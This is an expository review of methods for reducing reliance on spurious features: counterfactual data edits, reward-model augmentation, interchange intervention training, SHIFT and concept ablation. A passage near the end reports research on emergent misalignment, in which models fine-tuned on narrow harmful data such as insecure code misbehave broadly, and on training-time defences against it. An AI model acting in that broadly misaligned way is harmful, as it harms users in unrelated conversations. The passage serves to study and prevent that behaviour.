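### Why editing should weaken a spurious feature

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use a small linear model to explain the gains. Let x₁ be the wording that expresses an opinion, x₂ the genre of the film and y the label. A background variable z influences both the wording and the genre, but only the wording affects the label:

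x₁ = z + noise, x₂ = z + noise, y = x₁ + noise

Suppose that z and all the noise terms have variance 1, and fit a linear regression that predicts y from x₁ and x₂. If we observe x₁ exactly, the regression gives it a weight of 1 and gives genre a weight of 0. If we observe x₁ only with a measurement error of variance v, the weights become

weight on x₁ = 3 / (3 + 2v), weight on x₂ = v / (3 + 2v)

With v = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and with v = 3 they are equal. Genre now helps because it carries some information about z, and so about the part of the wording that the measurement missed. The words of a review are not measured with error, but a network that learns from limited data represents opinions imperfectly, and Kaushik and colleagues argue that this has a similar effect.

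An editor who rewrites the opinion but leaves the genre alone intervenes on x₁. The wording no longer depends on z, so genre carries no information about the label, and its weight falls to zero however large v is. The argument also works if the reviewer's opinion causes the words, rather than the reverse. In that case, genre gets some weight before editing even without measurement error, and the editor shows what the reviewer would have written with the opposite opinion.

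If this account is right, replacing the words that editors changed with random words should reduce a classifier's accuracy more on unfamiliar text than on familiar text. Replacing the other words should make it rely more on the features that matter, and so do relatively less harm on unfamiliar text. When the researchers replaced the edited words in the training reviews, a linear classifier's accuracy fell by 11 points on IMDb and 28.7 on Yelp. When they replaced the other words instead, its accuracy fell by 10 points on IMDb and rose by 1.5 on Yelp.

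BERT's results fitted the prediction less closely. It lost 18.4 points on IMDb and 31.4 on Yelp when random text replaced the edited words, and 16.1 and 13.6 points when random text replaced the unedited words. Replacing the unedited words therefore did not help BERT on Yelp. Words chosen automatically, by how much attention a network gave them or how sensitive its output was to them, did not show the predicted pattern.

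The same paper also corrected the earlier tests, whose out-of-domain sets contained unequal numbers of positive and negative texts. With equal numbers, counterfactual data still beat the same quantity of original reviews in all 12 comparisons, but some margins shrank a good deal. For Naive Bayes, a simple word-counting classifier, the advantage on Amazon reviews fell from 15.7 points to 4.3.

### What the same number of ordinary examples would have done

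Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran the missing out-of-domain test for inference in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa, a stronger variant of BERT, on three kinds of data: the 8,300 original and edited pairs, 8,300 ordinary pairs from the same source, and the 1,700 originals alone. They drew the ordinary set five times so that the result would not depend on one lucky sample. They tested the models on MNLI, whose premises come from ten sources of text, whereas the training premises all describe scenes.

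Adding the edited pairs to the 1,700 originals improved accuracy on MNLI about as much as adding ordinary pairs did. The two also gave similar results on most of the harder diagnostic sets, but not on one that appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which adds a "not" without changing the meaning. On that set, adding the edited pairs gave worse results than adding ordinary pairs, and worse even than using the originals alone.

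Huang and colleagues suspect that the general improvement came from more varied text. The originals contained 21,500 distinct four-word sequences, the augmented set contained 42,500, and the ordinary set of the same size contained 60,200. A minimal edit repeats most of the original sentence, so it adds less new language than a fresh example.

The comparison with the originals alone is the relevant one for someone who has 1,700 labelled pairs and no source of new ones, and there the edits help. Someone with money to spend also needs to know whether it would be better spent on new examples. Kaushik and colleagues paid 65 cents per edit, and workers needed about five minutes for a review and four for a sentence. Datasets of equal size are equal in cost only if writing a new example takes as long as editing an old one. Huang and colleagues cite work by Bowman et al. (2020) that found this to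 be roughly true for inference data, and they conclude that there was no obvious value in paying for the edits. They report that Khashabi et al. (2020) also found no advantage to edits for yes-or-no questions about a passage when an edit cost as much as a new example.

The film review results are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because the edited dataset gave better results than an unedited one of the same size. However, the comparison went no higher than 3,400 reviews. IMDb has 50,000 labelled reviews, and the original paper does not report how well a classifier trained on 19,000 of them performs on data from Amazon, Twitter or Yelp.

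### A toy model of edits that change too little

A label usually depends on several features, and an edit may change only one. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the example of a premise in which a woman is standing next to two children who are eating pizza. The hypothesis that two children are eating becomes false if an editor changes "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". A model trained with only the first edit can learn that the verb decides the label and the number doesn't matter, since "two" appears once with each label.

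They formalise this in a toy model where the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each feature equals y times a fixed strength, plus noise of variance 1. Two features, r₁ and r₂, are robust, meaning that they relate to the label in the same way everywhere. The third, s, is spurious. The strengths of r₁ and r₂ are m₁ and m₂, with m₁² + m₂² = 1, and s has strength 1 in the training data.

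An ideal edit flips the label and moves each edited feature to the typical value of the other class. Suppose it moves r₁ and leaves r₂ alone. Over the original and its twin, r₂ then has the same typical value with both labels. Its correlation with the label is zero, exactly as for s, and nothing in the data distinguishes the two. With unlimited training data, least-squares regression gives these weights:

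| Training data | r₁ | r₂ | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | m₁/3 | m₂/3 | 1/3 |
| Edits change r₁ and r₂ | m₁/2 | m₂/2 | 0 |
| Edits change r₁ only | m₁/(1 + m₁²) | 0 | 0 |

How much this matters depends on how s relates to the label in the test data. If the classifier predicts the sign of the weighted sum, the signal-to-noise ratio of that sum determines its accuracy. The next table gives its accuracy when s still predicts the label as it did in training, when s is uninformative, and when s predicts the opposite label.

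| Training data | s as in training | s uninformative | s reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Edits change r₁ and r₂ | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Edits change r₁ only, m₁² = 3/4 | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Edits change r₁ only, m₁² = 1/4 | 69% | 69% | 69% |

Joshi and He analyse the middle column, comparing models by how far their outputs lie from those of the ideal robust model. They report that partial edits are worse than no edits if m₁² is below about 0.77, but their derivation leaves out the correlation between r₁ and r₂. Including it lowers the threshold to one half, and comparing models by accuracy gives the same threshold. They are still right that edits to only the lesser part of the robust signal can be worse than no edits.

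The outer columns show that the result also depends on the test data. Even poor edits beat ordinary data when the spurious feature reverses, but even perfect edits do worse than ordinary data when the feature remains predictive, because they remove a useful cue. Two studies with equally good edits could therefore reach opposite conclusions by testing on different data.

### Variety of edits in real data

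Joshi and He sorted the edited inference pairs by type of edit to see whether real models neglect unedited features. They trained RoBERTa on either 700 originals plus 700 edits of a single type or 1,400 ordinary pairs, then tested it on each type of edit. The figures below are percentage accuracies, averaged over five samples of the data.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
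|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.1 | 71.4 | 73.8 | 69.1 | 66.8 | 63.6 |
| Word replacements | 81.8 | 74.0 | 74.9 | 72.4 | 68.8 | 67.0 |
| Insertions | 71.1 | 79.0 | 71.7 | 68.2 | 57.8 | 68.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.2 | 76.6 | 75.4 | 70.8 | 67.3 | 70.4 |

Training on insertions helps with insertions and deletions but, as predicted, leaves the model worse on the other four kinds of edit than training on ordinary data does. The nine-point loss on negation is an uncertain estimate because that test has only 80 examples.

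The other two rows show no harm. In the paper's main table, which uses a single sample of pairs, models trained on word replacements did worse than models trained on ordinary data on all five of the other tests. In the averages above, they did slightly better on all five. There is therefore good evidence that models learn best what the edits change, but good evidence that they unlearn the rest exists only for insertions.

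With the total fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose as the training data covered more kinds of edit, as the toy model implies. Collecting more edits did not have the same effect. Edited data beat ordinary data on MNLI below about 2,000 examples, but beyond that its benefit levelled off and ordinary data did better, presumably because workers kept making the same kinds of change. In the question-answering data, adding more edits lowered out-of-domain performance.

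Edited data also helped less when the starting model was better. On MNLI, BERT scored about the same with edited data (60.2 per cent) as with ordinary data (59.7 per cent). RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored lower with edited data (70.0 per cent) than with ordinary data (73.8 per cent).

Mixing the edited examples with many more unedited ones removed most of the harm. When Joshi and He used 7,000 examples, of which only 700 were edits, even the models trained on insertions did about as well as the ordinary baseline on every kind of edit. Across all kinds, they scored 72.9 per cent, compared with 71.4 for the baseline.

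### Edits that strengthen a spurious feature

Workers who must make a sentence false with a small change often add "not". Each such edit is correct, but thousands of them make "not" a better predictor of contradiction in the dataset. Joshi and He found that, among hypotheses with a negation word in the inference data, a larger share were labelled as contradictions in the edited data than in the ordinary data.

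The models learned to associate negation with contradiction. On ordinary MNLI examples whose hypothesis contains a negation but does not contradict the premise, accuracy was 63.3 per cent after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7 per cent after training on edited data. On examples with the added phrase that Huang and colleagues used, the figures were 57.5 and 49.6 per cent respectively. This supports their guess about why that test had gone badly.

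The edits also strengthened a second known cue, the overlap in wording between premise and hypothesis. When nearly all the words of a hypothesis occur in the premise, entailment is the more likely label in ordinary data, and it was even more likely in the edited data. The effect on accuracy cannot be seen, because models trained on either kind of data scored under 10 per cent on the test designed to expose this cue.

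The causal argument assumed that an editor changes only the robust features. But editors can only change words, and a word that correctly flips the label of one example may be a misleading cue in another. When editors leave a spurious cue such as "horror" unchanged, it appears with both labels, which removes its correlation with the label. Spurious cues that editors use to flip the label may become more strongly correlated with it.

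### Edits written by models

If the problem is cost and repetition, a language model might write more varied edits more cheaply. Kaushik and colleagues tried four early systems designed to turn positive reviews into negative ones and vice versa. In all 16 comparisons on Amazon reviews, classifiers trained with the systems' output did worse than classifiers trained on an equal number of original reviews.

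Later systems did better by dropping the requirement that edits be minimal. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write looser variations, which resemble the original review but allow larger changes and more natural wording. Training on these variations improved sentiment classification on both familiar and out-of-domain text, and in some settings it worked better than training on human-written edits. This result fits the evidence on variety, but looser editing gives up some of the control that matched pairs are meant to provide.

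The number of counterfactuals added also affects generalisation. *CREST* (2023) added model-written counterfactuals to IMDb reviews in different proportions. Adding a set only 4 per cent the size of the full training set, filtered to keep counterfactuals whose label had really flipped, improved accuracy on every out-of-domain set and helped more than human edits did. At 85 per cent, out-of-domain accuracy had begun to fall.

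A 2026 method called "counterfactual training" trains on counterfactual explanations, which are inputs altered until the model's own prediction changes. The edits in counterfactually augmented data instead change the correct label, whatever the model would have predicted.

### Counterfactual questions and transfer to new causal problems

A training example can also contain an explicit counterfactual question. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles such as this one. Anna is happy if she gets at least 4 candies, and Bill is happy if he gets at least 6. Dave is happy if Anna and Bill both are, or if he gets at least 10. Anna gets 5, Bill gets 7 and Dave gets 2. The factual question is whether Dave is happy, and the answer is yes. The counterfactual question is whether Dave would be happy if Anna were not happy regardless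 of her candies, and the answer is no.

Anna's happiness was therefore necessary for Dave's. If Dave had 11 candies, he would be happy in both cases, and her happiness would not be necessary. To judge necessity, a model has to answer both questions correctly for the same distribution of candies. So Hüyük and colleagues measured both the share of wrong answers and an inconsistency rate, the share of cases in which the two answers together imply the wrong causal relation.

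They fine-tuned Phi-3 mini, a small language model, in several ways. Supervised training gave it correct answers to copy. Preference training sampled several of its own answers and rewarded the correct ones. A third version, causal consistency feedback, asked the factual and counterfactual questions in one dialogue and rewarded pairs of answers that implied the right relation. In the puzzle, training on both kinds of question reduced inconsistency about sufficiency (whether the cause would have produced the effect), but training on either kind alone did not. Every method had the same number of questions and answers, so the improvement came from the mixture rather than from more data.

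Hüyük and colleagues then tested whether the skill carries over to causal relations not covered in training. They distinguish four kinds of transfer. Common-cause transfer keeps the cause and changes the effect, while common-effect transfer keeps the effect and changes the cause. In a chain A → B → C, inductive transfer goes from A → B and B → C to A → C, and deductive transfer goes from A → C and one of the two steps to the other step.

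The table covers three more realistic problems: choosing breast cancer treatment, detecting faults in power lines and answering a school mathematics question. Each figure is the model's error rate after fine-tuning divided by its error rate before, so values above 1 mean fine-tuning increased the error rate.

| Trained on | Tested on | Supervised, factual only | Supervised, both kinds | Consistency feedback |
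|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | X → Y | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| X → Y | X → another effect | 1.35 | 1.17 | 2.04 |
| X → Y | another cause → Y | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| A → B and B → C | A → C | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| A → B and A → C | B → C | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| A → C and B → C | A → B | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Common-cause transfer failed for every method, and consistency feedback doubled the errors. One likely reason is that the effect changes, so the model has to predict an outcome it was not trained on and may answer about the old one instead. When only the cause changes, the model still has to predict the same outcome, so much of what it learned applies.

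These comparisons are less well controlled than those in the puzzle. The researchers equalised the number of contexts (such as patients) but not the number of questions, so training on both kinds of question used twice as many examples as training on factual ones alone. That is reasonable if patients are the scarce resource, but some of the gain may come from the extra examples. Each row also averages over at most three problems.

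Transfer from A → B and A → C to B → C faces the problem that mediation analysis is meant to solve. If A also affects C directly, we cannot tell from its effects on B and C how much of its effect on C passes through B. When Hüyük and colleagues built a version of the puzzle with this direct effect, deduction from the shared cause A became virtually impossible. In the other deductive setting, where the examples intervened on B itself, deduction was possible to some extent.

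### Pairs of answers for reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model or to choose among its answers. The reward model learns from pairs of answers, each labelled with the one people preferred. If people tended to prefer longer or better-formatted answers, the reward model may learn to reward length and formatting.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Crome, a method that adds two kinds of synthetic pair to the reward model's training data. The first kind is a counterfactual example in the usual sense. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. The reward model is then trained to prefer the better version.

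The second kind pairs two existing answers with an unrelated question, such as two answers about photosynthesis with a question about income tax. Neither answer is useful, so the reward model must score them equally, even if one is longer and better formatted.

This second kind of pair addresses the difficulty that inserted negations caused in the inference data. A rewrite that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer, in which case training on the first kind of pair also teaches a preference for length. When the question is unrelated, the two answers still differ in length but neither is preferred. In the researchers' comparison of variants, training with only the first kind performed worst, behind every version that also included pairs labelled as ties.

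On RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, a version of Crome based on the model Gemma-2-9B scored 87.8 per cent. A reward model trained on the original pairs scored 81.2 per cent, and RRM, an earlier augmentation method, scored 82.5 per cent. On a version of the test altered with paraphrases, irrelevant text and other changes that preserve meaning, Crome was more accurate under 21 of 23 kinds of change.

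Crome had higher average accuracy than RRM in all six combinations of three base models and two types of reward model, by 1.1 to 5.5 points. Most of the gain came from questions about safety and reasoning. Crome was slightly worse than RRM on ordinary chat in five of the six combinations, and worse on difficult chat in three.

Some of the benefit may also come from the model that generates the examples. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash, which they used in the main experiments, with the weaker Gemma-3-27B, the method's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than pass on the generating model's knowledge.

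### When edited inputs are worth their cost

The case for counterfactual examples is strongest when a spurious feature is known to stop predicting the label, or to predict the opposite label, where the model will be used, and when more ordinary data would not remove the feature's correlation with the label. If horror films get bad reviews throughout IMDb, for example, collecting more IMDb reviews won't help much. If the model will instead be used on a wider range of text, as with MNLI, more varied ordinary examples may help more.

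Edits also need to cover most of the features that properly decide the label. They may therefore suit sentiment better than inference, because words of praise and blame largely determine sentiment and carry over from films to restaurants. In inference, almost any word can decide the answer. Checking the edits for new regularities, such as a surplus of "not", takes little effort and should come before training. If one appears, the reward-model results suggest adding examples that contain the same regularity but leave the label unchanged.

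Edited examples helped most clearly when the training set had a few thousand examples or fewer, or when they made up a small share of a larger set. Stronger pretrained models gained less. For a capable model with plenty of ordinary data, edited pairs may be more useful for testing than for training. Huang and colleagues found no reason to pay for them as training data but still recommend them for finding gaps that standard tests miss.

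## Training on internal states and removing mediators

Besides editing training inputs, researchers can intervene on a network's activations, either during training, to shape what the network learns, or afterwards, to remove components that carry a spurious feature. In small experiments, both methods have improved accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. They require knowledge that the training labels don't provide, such as a causal model of the task or a person's judgement about which features matter.

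### Turning the patching test into a training objective

Causal abstraction compares a network with a simple causal model by intervening on both in matching ways. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, trained networks to pass this comparison. In their method, interchange intervention training, a researcher writes down a causal model of the task and assigns each intermediate variable V to a group of activations N. Each training example is a pair of inputs, a base b and a source s:

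loss = sum over pairs (b, s) of mismatch(network output on b with N taken from s, causal model output on b with V taken from s)

The causal model supplies the correct answer for every patched run, and gradient descent adjusts the network's weights as usual. If the loss reaches zero, the causal model is an exact causal abstraction of the network.

Their smallest example is a network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1:

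h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂, h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, output = h₁ + h₂ − 1

A positive output means True. The network gets all four inputs right, but it fails 6 of the 32 patches that test whether h₁ stores x₁ and h₂ stores x₂. One training step repairs this:

1. Run the source input (1, 0) and save h₁, which is 0.45.
2. Run the base input (0, 1), where h₂ is 0.5, and overwrite h₁ with 0.45.
3. Compare the outputs. The network gives 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, or False. In the causal model, the first variable is true in the source and the second is true in the base, so the answer should be True.
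4. Adjust the weights to raise the output. The weight from x₁ to h₁ rises from 0.45 to 0.501, the weight from x₂ to h₂ rises from 0.5 to 0.551, and the constant rises from −1 to −0.949. The output weights also rise slightly.

The network now passes all 32 patches, although its loss is still above zero. The update to h₁ came from the source run and the update to h₂ from the base run. In a larger network, the layers below the patch process both inputs, so their weights receive two updates.

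No input gives h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.5 at the same time, so no edited training example could have produced this step.

### Results on systematic generalisation

Geiger and colleagues first tested the method on images made of four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit is a pointer to the answer, which is the top-right digit if the pointer is 0 to 3, the bottom-left if it is 4 to 6 and the bottom-right if it is 7 to 9. The training images never have a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, and they also exclude certain digits from the bottom corners. To do well on the test images, the network has to recognise digits in corners where they never appeared during training.

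The comparison included two other ways of using the causal model. Multi-task training also trains the network to make each digit readable from the activations assigned to it. Data augmentation copies a quadrant of one image into another and uses the causal model to label the result. All the networks got at least 99 per cent of the training images right. The table shows percentages on the test images.

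| Training | Correct answers | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| Multi-task | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| Data augmentation | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Interchange interventions, same corner only | 0.1 | 16.9 |
| Interchange interventions, any corner | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| Any corner, plus multi-task | 96.0 | 96.6 |

When patches went only between matching corners, the network followed the causal model on 99.5 per cent of patches between training images but still failed on the test images. Following the right algorithm on training images therefore did not ensure that the network would follow it on new ones.

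Patching activations from one corner into another helped. It trains the network to treat a 1 the same way wherever it appears. It also supplies the missing cases, because the activations for a 1 at the bottom left can now appear in the place for the top right. Data augmentation does much the same with pixels, so most of the improvement from 0 to 94 per cent seems to come from filling the gap in the training data. Patching activations instead of pixels adds about three points.

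The second task was navigation. A network receives a command and a map and must produce the steps that take an agent to the right object. The causal model works out the target's size, colour and shape, then its distance from the agent in each direction. These are the percentages of exactly correct action sequences:

| Training | New colour combinations | New size combinations | New directions | New lengths |
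|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Multi-task | 76.9 | 39.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Interchange interventions | 74.1 | 65.7 | 0.3 | 10.2 |
| Both | 80.4 | 74.8 | 14.7 | 25.8 |

Used alone, interchange intervention training clearly beat multi-task training only on size. Combining the two worked best everywhere, though it still failed on most of the new directions and lengths. The comparison didn't include data augmentation, so we can't tell whether it would have come as close as it did on the digits.

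On the third task, natural language inference with artificial sentences, BERT trained with interchange interventions reached nearly 100 per cent on both accuracy and interchange intervention accuracy when the researchers aligned the causal variable with layer 6 or later. Data augmentation also produced perfect answers, but with very low interchange intervention accuracy, so BERT could generalise on this task without the proposed causal structure. The added benefit of interchange intervention training was a network whose workings match a known description.

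### Sparse features and a fast estimate of their effects

Without a causal model, researchers can instead look for the components that a trained network relies on and remove the unwanted ones. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a direction learned from a large body of text, and each f is the strength of that direction in x. The term b is a constant, and ε is the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training penalises reconstruction error and the total size of the strengths, so only a few features are strongly active at once. Marks and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, each with 64 times as many features as its input vector has entries.

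The error ε accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations. Marks and colleagues kept it as a separate term in the calculation so that rewriting the activations this way does not change the model's output.

With so many features, patching each one separately would take too long. Attribution patching estimates all the indirect effects together by treating the output as a straight-line function of each feature:

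estimated effect = gradient of the output at the original value × (replacement value − original value)

This estimate takes two ordinary runs to get the two values and one backward pass to get the gradients. It is poor when the gradient changes between the two values. For example, if the output is f² and we replace f = 0 with f = 3, the true effect is 9, but the estimate is 0 because the gradient at f = 0 is 0.

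Marks and colleagues therefore used a slower version based on integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over ten points between the two values. In the example, the gradient averages 3.3 over the points 0.3, 0.6, and so on up to 3, so the estimate is 3.3 × 3 = 9.9. In Pythia-70M, the simple estimate was generally accurate but too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where averaging improved it.

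People also found the features easier to understand than neurons. Marks and colleagues asked raters from an online group of machine learning researchers to score each component's interpretability from 0 to 100. The features most important to the profession classifier described below averaged 81.5, while the most important neurons averaged 36.0.

### SHIFT: removing what a person judges irrelevant

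Marks and colleagues used these features to correct a classifier's reliance on gender, a problem that its training data did not reveal. The classifier labels short biographies as describing either a professor or a nurse. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could achieve perfect accuracy on it using only the words "he" and "she". Adding edited biographies of female professors and male nurses would break this correlation, but the aim was to correct the classifier without such examples.

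The classifier was a simple linear model that used Pythia-70M's activations, averaged over the biography. The method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate the effect of setting each feature to zero on the classifier's accuracy, and keep the features with large effects. There were 67.
2. Inspect each one. Marks and colleagues looked at the passages that activated a feature most strongly and at the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it.
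3. Ablate the features that seem irrelevant to the task. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased data while those features stay ablated.

One feature they removed responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely. One they kept responded to "nurse" and "RN".

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, the gender column gives the percentage of cases in which the classifier chose the profession that went with the person's gender in the training data, so 50 is ideal. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

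| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

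SHIFT with retraining performed almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. Concept bottleneck probing helped less. It lets the classifier use only the similarity between a biography's activations and those for 20 relevant keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". Choosing features by hand worked at least as well as choosing them with gender labels from the balanced data, which SHIFT never used. Selecting neurons instead of features worked much worse, even with those labels. Marks and colleagues abandoned their attempt to select neurons by hand because they could interpret almost none of them.

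Causal tracing did not show where to edit a fact, but estimated effects helped in SHIFT because ablation can remove only a signal that a component already carries. The researchers also removed all 55 features together and measured the result, so they did not have to assume that the separate effects add up.

This evidence comes from one small model and one pair of professions, and gender is an unusually easy spurious feature to recognise. A person who sees a feature respond to "she" in a biography knows at once that it shouldn't be used to predict someone's profession. Judging a feature is much harder in a task where nobody knows which clues are legitimate.

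### Removing a concept while the model learns

SHIFT removes features from a finished classifier. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes them during training. As *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it, the method ablates labelled concept directions from the residual stream. Someone first has to find a direction and identify the concept it represents, for example by inspecting sparse features. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, then training replaces each activation vector h with

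h − (h · v)v

which has no component along v. The model can't reduce its training error by using the concept, so it has to fit the data in some other way.

A toy model shows why the timing matters. The output is pr + qs, where r is the intended feature, s is the unwanted one, and training adjusts p and q from zero. Both features equal 1 in all the training data, and the correct output is 1. Ordinary gradient descent gives p = q = 0.5. If s is absent during training, p becomes 1 and q stays at zero.

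| | Training input (r = 1, s = 1) | New input (r = 0, s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary training, then remove s | 0.5 | 0 |
| Remove s during training, then restore it | 1 | 0 |

Removing s after training damages performance on the intended task because the model has come to depend on it. Removing s during training avoids this if r is enough to fit the data, but it only prevents new reliance. If q had started at 0.3, it would have stayed there, because the training loss does not depend on the weight of an absent feature.

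Researchers have used this kind of operation against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested removing a small set of directions from the model's activations on every run during fine-tuning. The rate of broad misalignment was 0.0 per cent, compared with 27.5 per cent when the same number of random directions were removed. Adding the first set of directions to the original model's activations produced broad misalignment without fine-tuning.

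The directions overlapped with one associated with ordinary assistant behaviour, so removing them might have worked by disrupting that behaviour in general. In a repeat of the experiment with the overlap taken out, broad misalignment was still 0.0 per cent. The average alignment score was 92.4, compared with 34.0 for the model fine-tuned without the intervention.

A defence against misalignment is of little use if it also stops the model from learning the narrow task. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tested several related methods for this problem. The narrow task was itself harmful, so harmful behaviour within it showed that the model had learned the task. Penalising departures from the original model's predictions reduced broad misalignment, but the more it did so, the less the model learned of the narrow task. Persona vectors, which intervene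 along a direction linked to a character trait, had the same problem. Only mixing general training examples into the data preserved the narrow behaviour on all four datasets, but in the simplest version, adding more of them made the model's answers less coherent.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) adds a penalty whenever fine-tuning pushes selected sparse features further in the direction associated with misalignment than they were in the original model. Misalignment can still return with prolonged training. The penalty leaves all other components free to change, so the model may learn the same behaviour through them.

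Ablation also removes any useful information along the direction. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* proposes changing the weight gradients instead of the activations, so that the model keeps the concept but doesn't learn the spurious link. Its method finds the direction without labels, using the weight changes that fine-tuning makes. Whether this works may depend on the direction and the task, since projecting the misalignment directions out of the weight gradient had no effect in the persona experiments.

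### A network in which concepts carry the whole effect

Another option is to build named mediators into the network. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) introduces CCW-Net (Causal Concept Wrapper Network), which is built on top of a trained network whose weights stay fixed. An encoder turns that network's activations into one vector per concept, such as "climb" or "dive" for an aircraft. A final attention layer computes the output from the concept vectors alone.

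The input can affect the output only through the concept vectors, so its natural direct effect is zero by construction. Because the vectors together would mediate the whole effect regardless of what they represented, Rountree and colleagues also had to divide the effect between individual concepts.

They used interventional indirect effects, which statisticians developed for cases with several mediators. Suppose that a condition changes from a to a\*. With a direct effect of zero, the interventional indirect effect of mediator j is the average of

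Y(Mⱼ from a\*, other mediators from a) − Y(all mediators from a)

Here "from a\*" means drawn from the values that the mediator takes under a\*. This avoids the cross-world counterfactuals that natural effects require. The effects satisfy

total effect = direct effect + sum of the indirect effects + residual

The sum is exact because the residual is defined as whatever the separate effects leave out, including interactions. If we rewrite the earlier toy equation with two mediators, Y = 2M₁ + 3M₂ + 4M₁M₂, and change both from 0 to 1, the residual is 4, which comes from the interaction term.

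To compare concepts, Rountree and colleagues switch the concept vectors one after another and average each one's effect over all possible orders, a calculation known as the Shapley value. Switching M₁ adds 2 if it goes first and 6 if it goes second, so its share is 4. Switching M₂ adds 3 if it goes first and 7 if it goes second, so its share is 5. The shares sum to 9, the effect of switching both. By convention, this method divides the interaction equally between the two. In practice, a residual can arise because the method combines concept vectors from different inputs, while the vectors in any real input come from the same scene.

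The training objective also includes several penalties. One penalises interactions, so that the concepts' separate contributions add up. Another requires the concepts present in an input to produce the correct output by themselves. A third, called necessity, replaces the vector of an absent concept with one typical of its presence and penalises any change in the output. This is odd, because if "climb" controls the aircraft, switching it on should change the output.

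Rountree and colleagues then measured what share of the effect passed through concepts that were present. The earlier concept model was the Concept Wrapper Network for the first two tasks and a standard concept bottleneck model for the bird task.

| Share through concepts that are present | Aircraft control | Car racing | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW-Net with the penalties | 94.5% | 89.8% | not tested |
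| CCW-Net without the penalties | 88.1% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| Earlier concept model | 50.0% | 33.1% | 41.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from the architecture, in which a concept vector of zero adds nothing to the output. In car racing, the gain from the penalties is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. On the first two tasks, the earlier model's shares are what we would expect if the effect were spread evenly over all the concepts, even though it identified the concepts with at least 90 per cent accuracy. As with probing classifiers, accurate recognition doesn't show that the output depends on the concept.

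In car racing, this attribution came with larger prediction errors. With one number per concept, CCW-Net's error in predicting the driving commands was 0.042, compared with 0.0015 for the earlier model, although both could complete the track. In separate runs with 16 numbers per concept, CCW-Net's error fell to 0.0025, but the share of the effect passing through the correct concept also fell, to 75 per cent. The experiments used test data from the same sources as the training data, so they don't show whether routing the effect through named concepts improves generalisation.

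### What each method has to know in advance

| Method | What someone must supply |
|---|---|
| Interchange intervention training | a causal model of the task, and a choice of which activations hold each variable |
| SHIFT | a sparse autoencoder, and a judgement about each important feature |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | directions labelled with the unwanted concepts |
| CCW-Net | a list of concepts, and labels for them on training examples |

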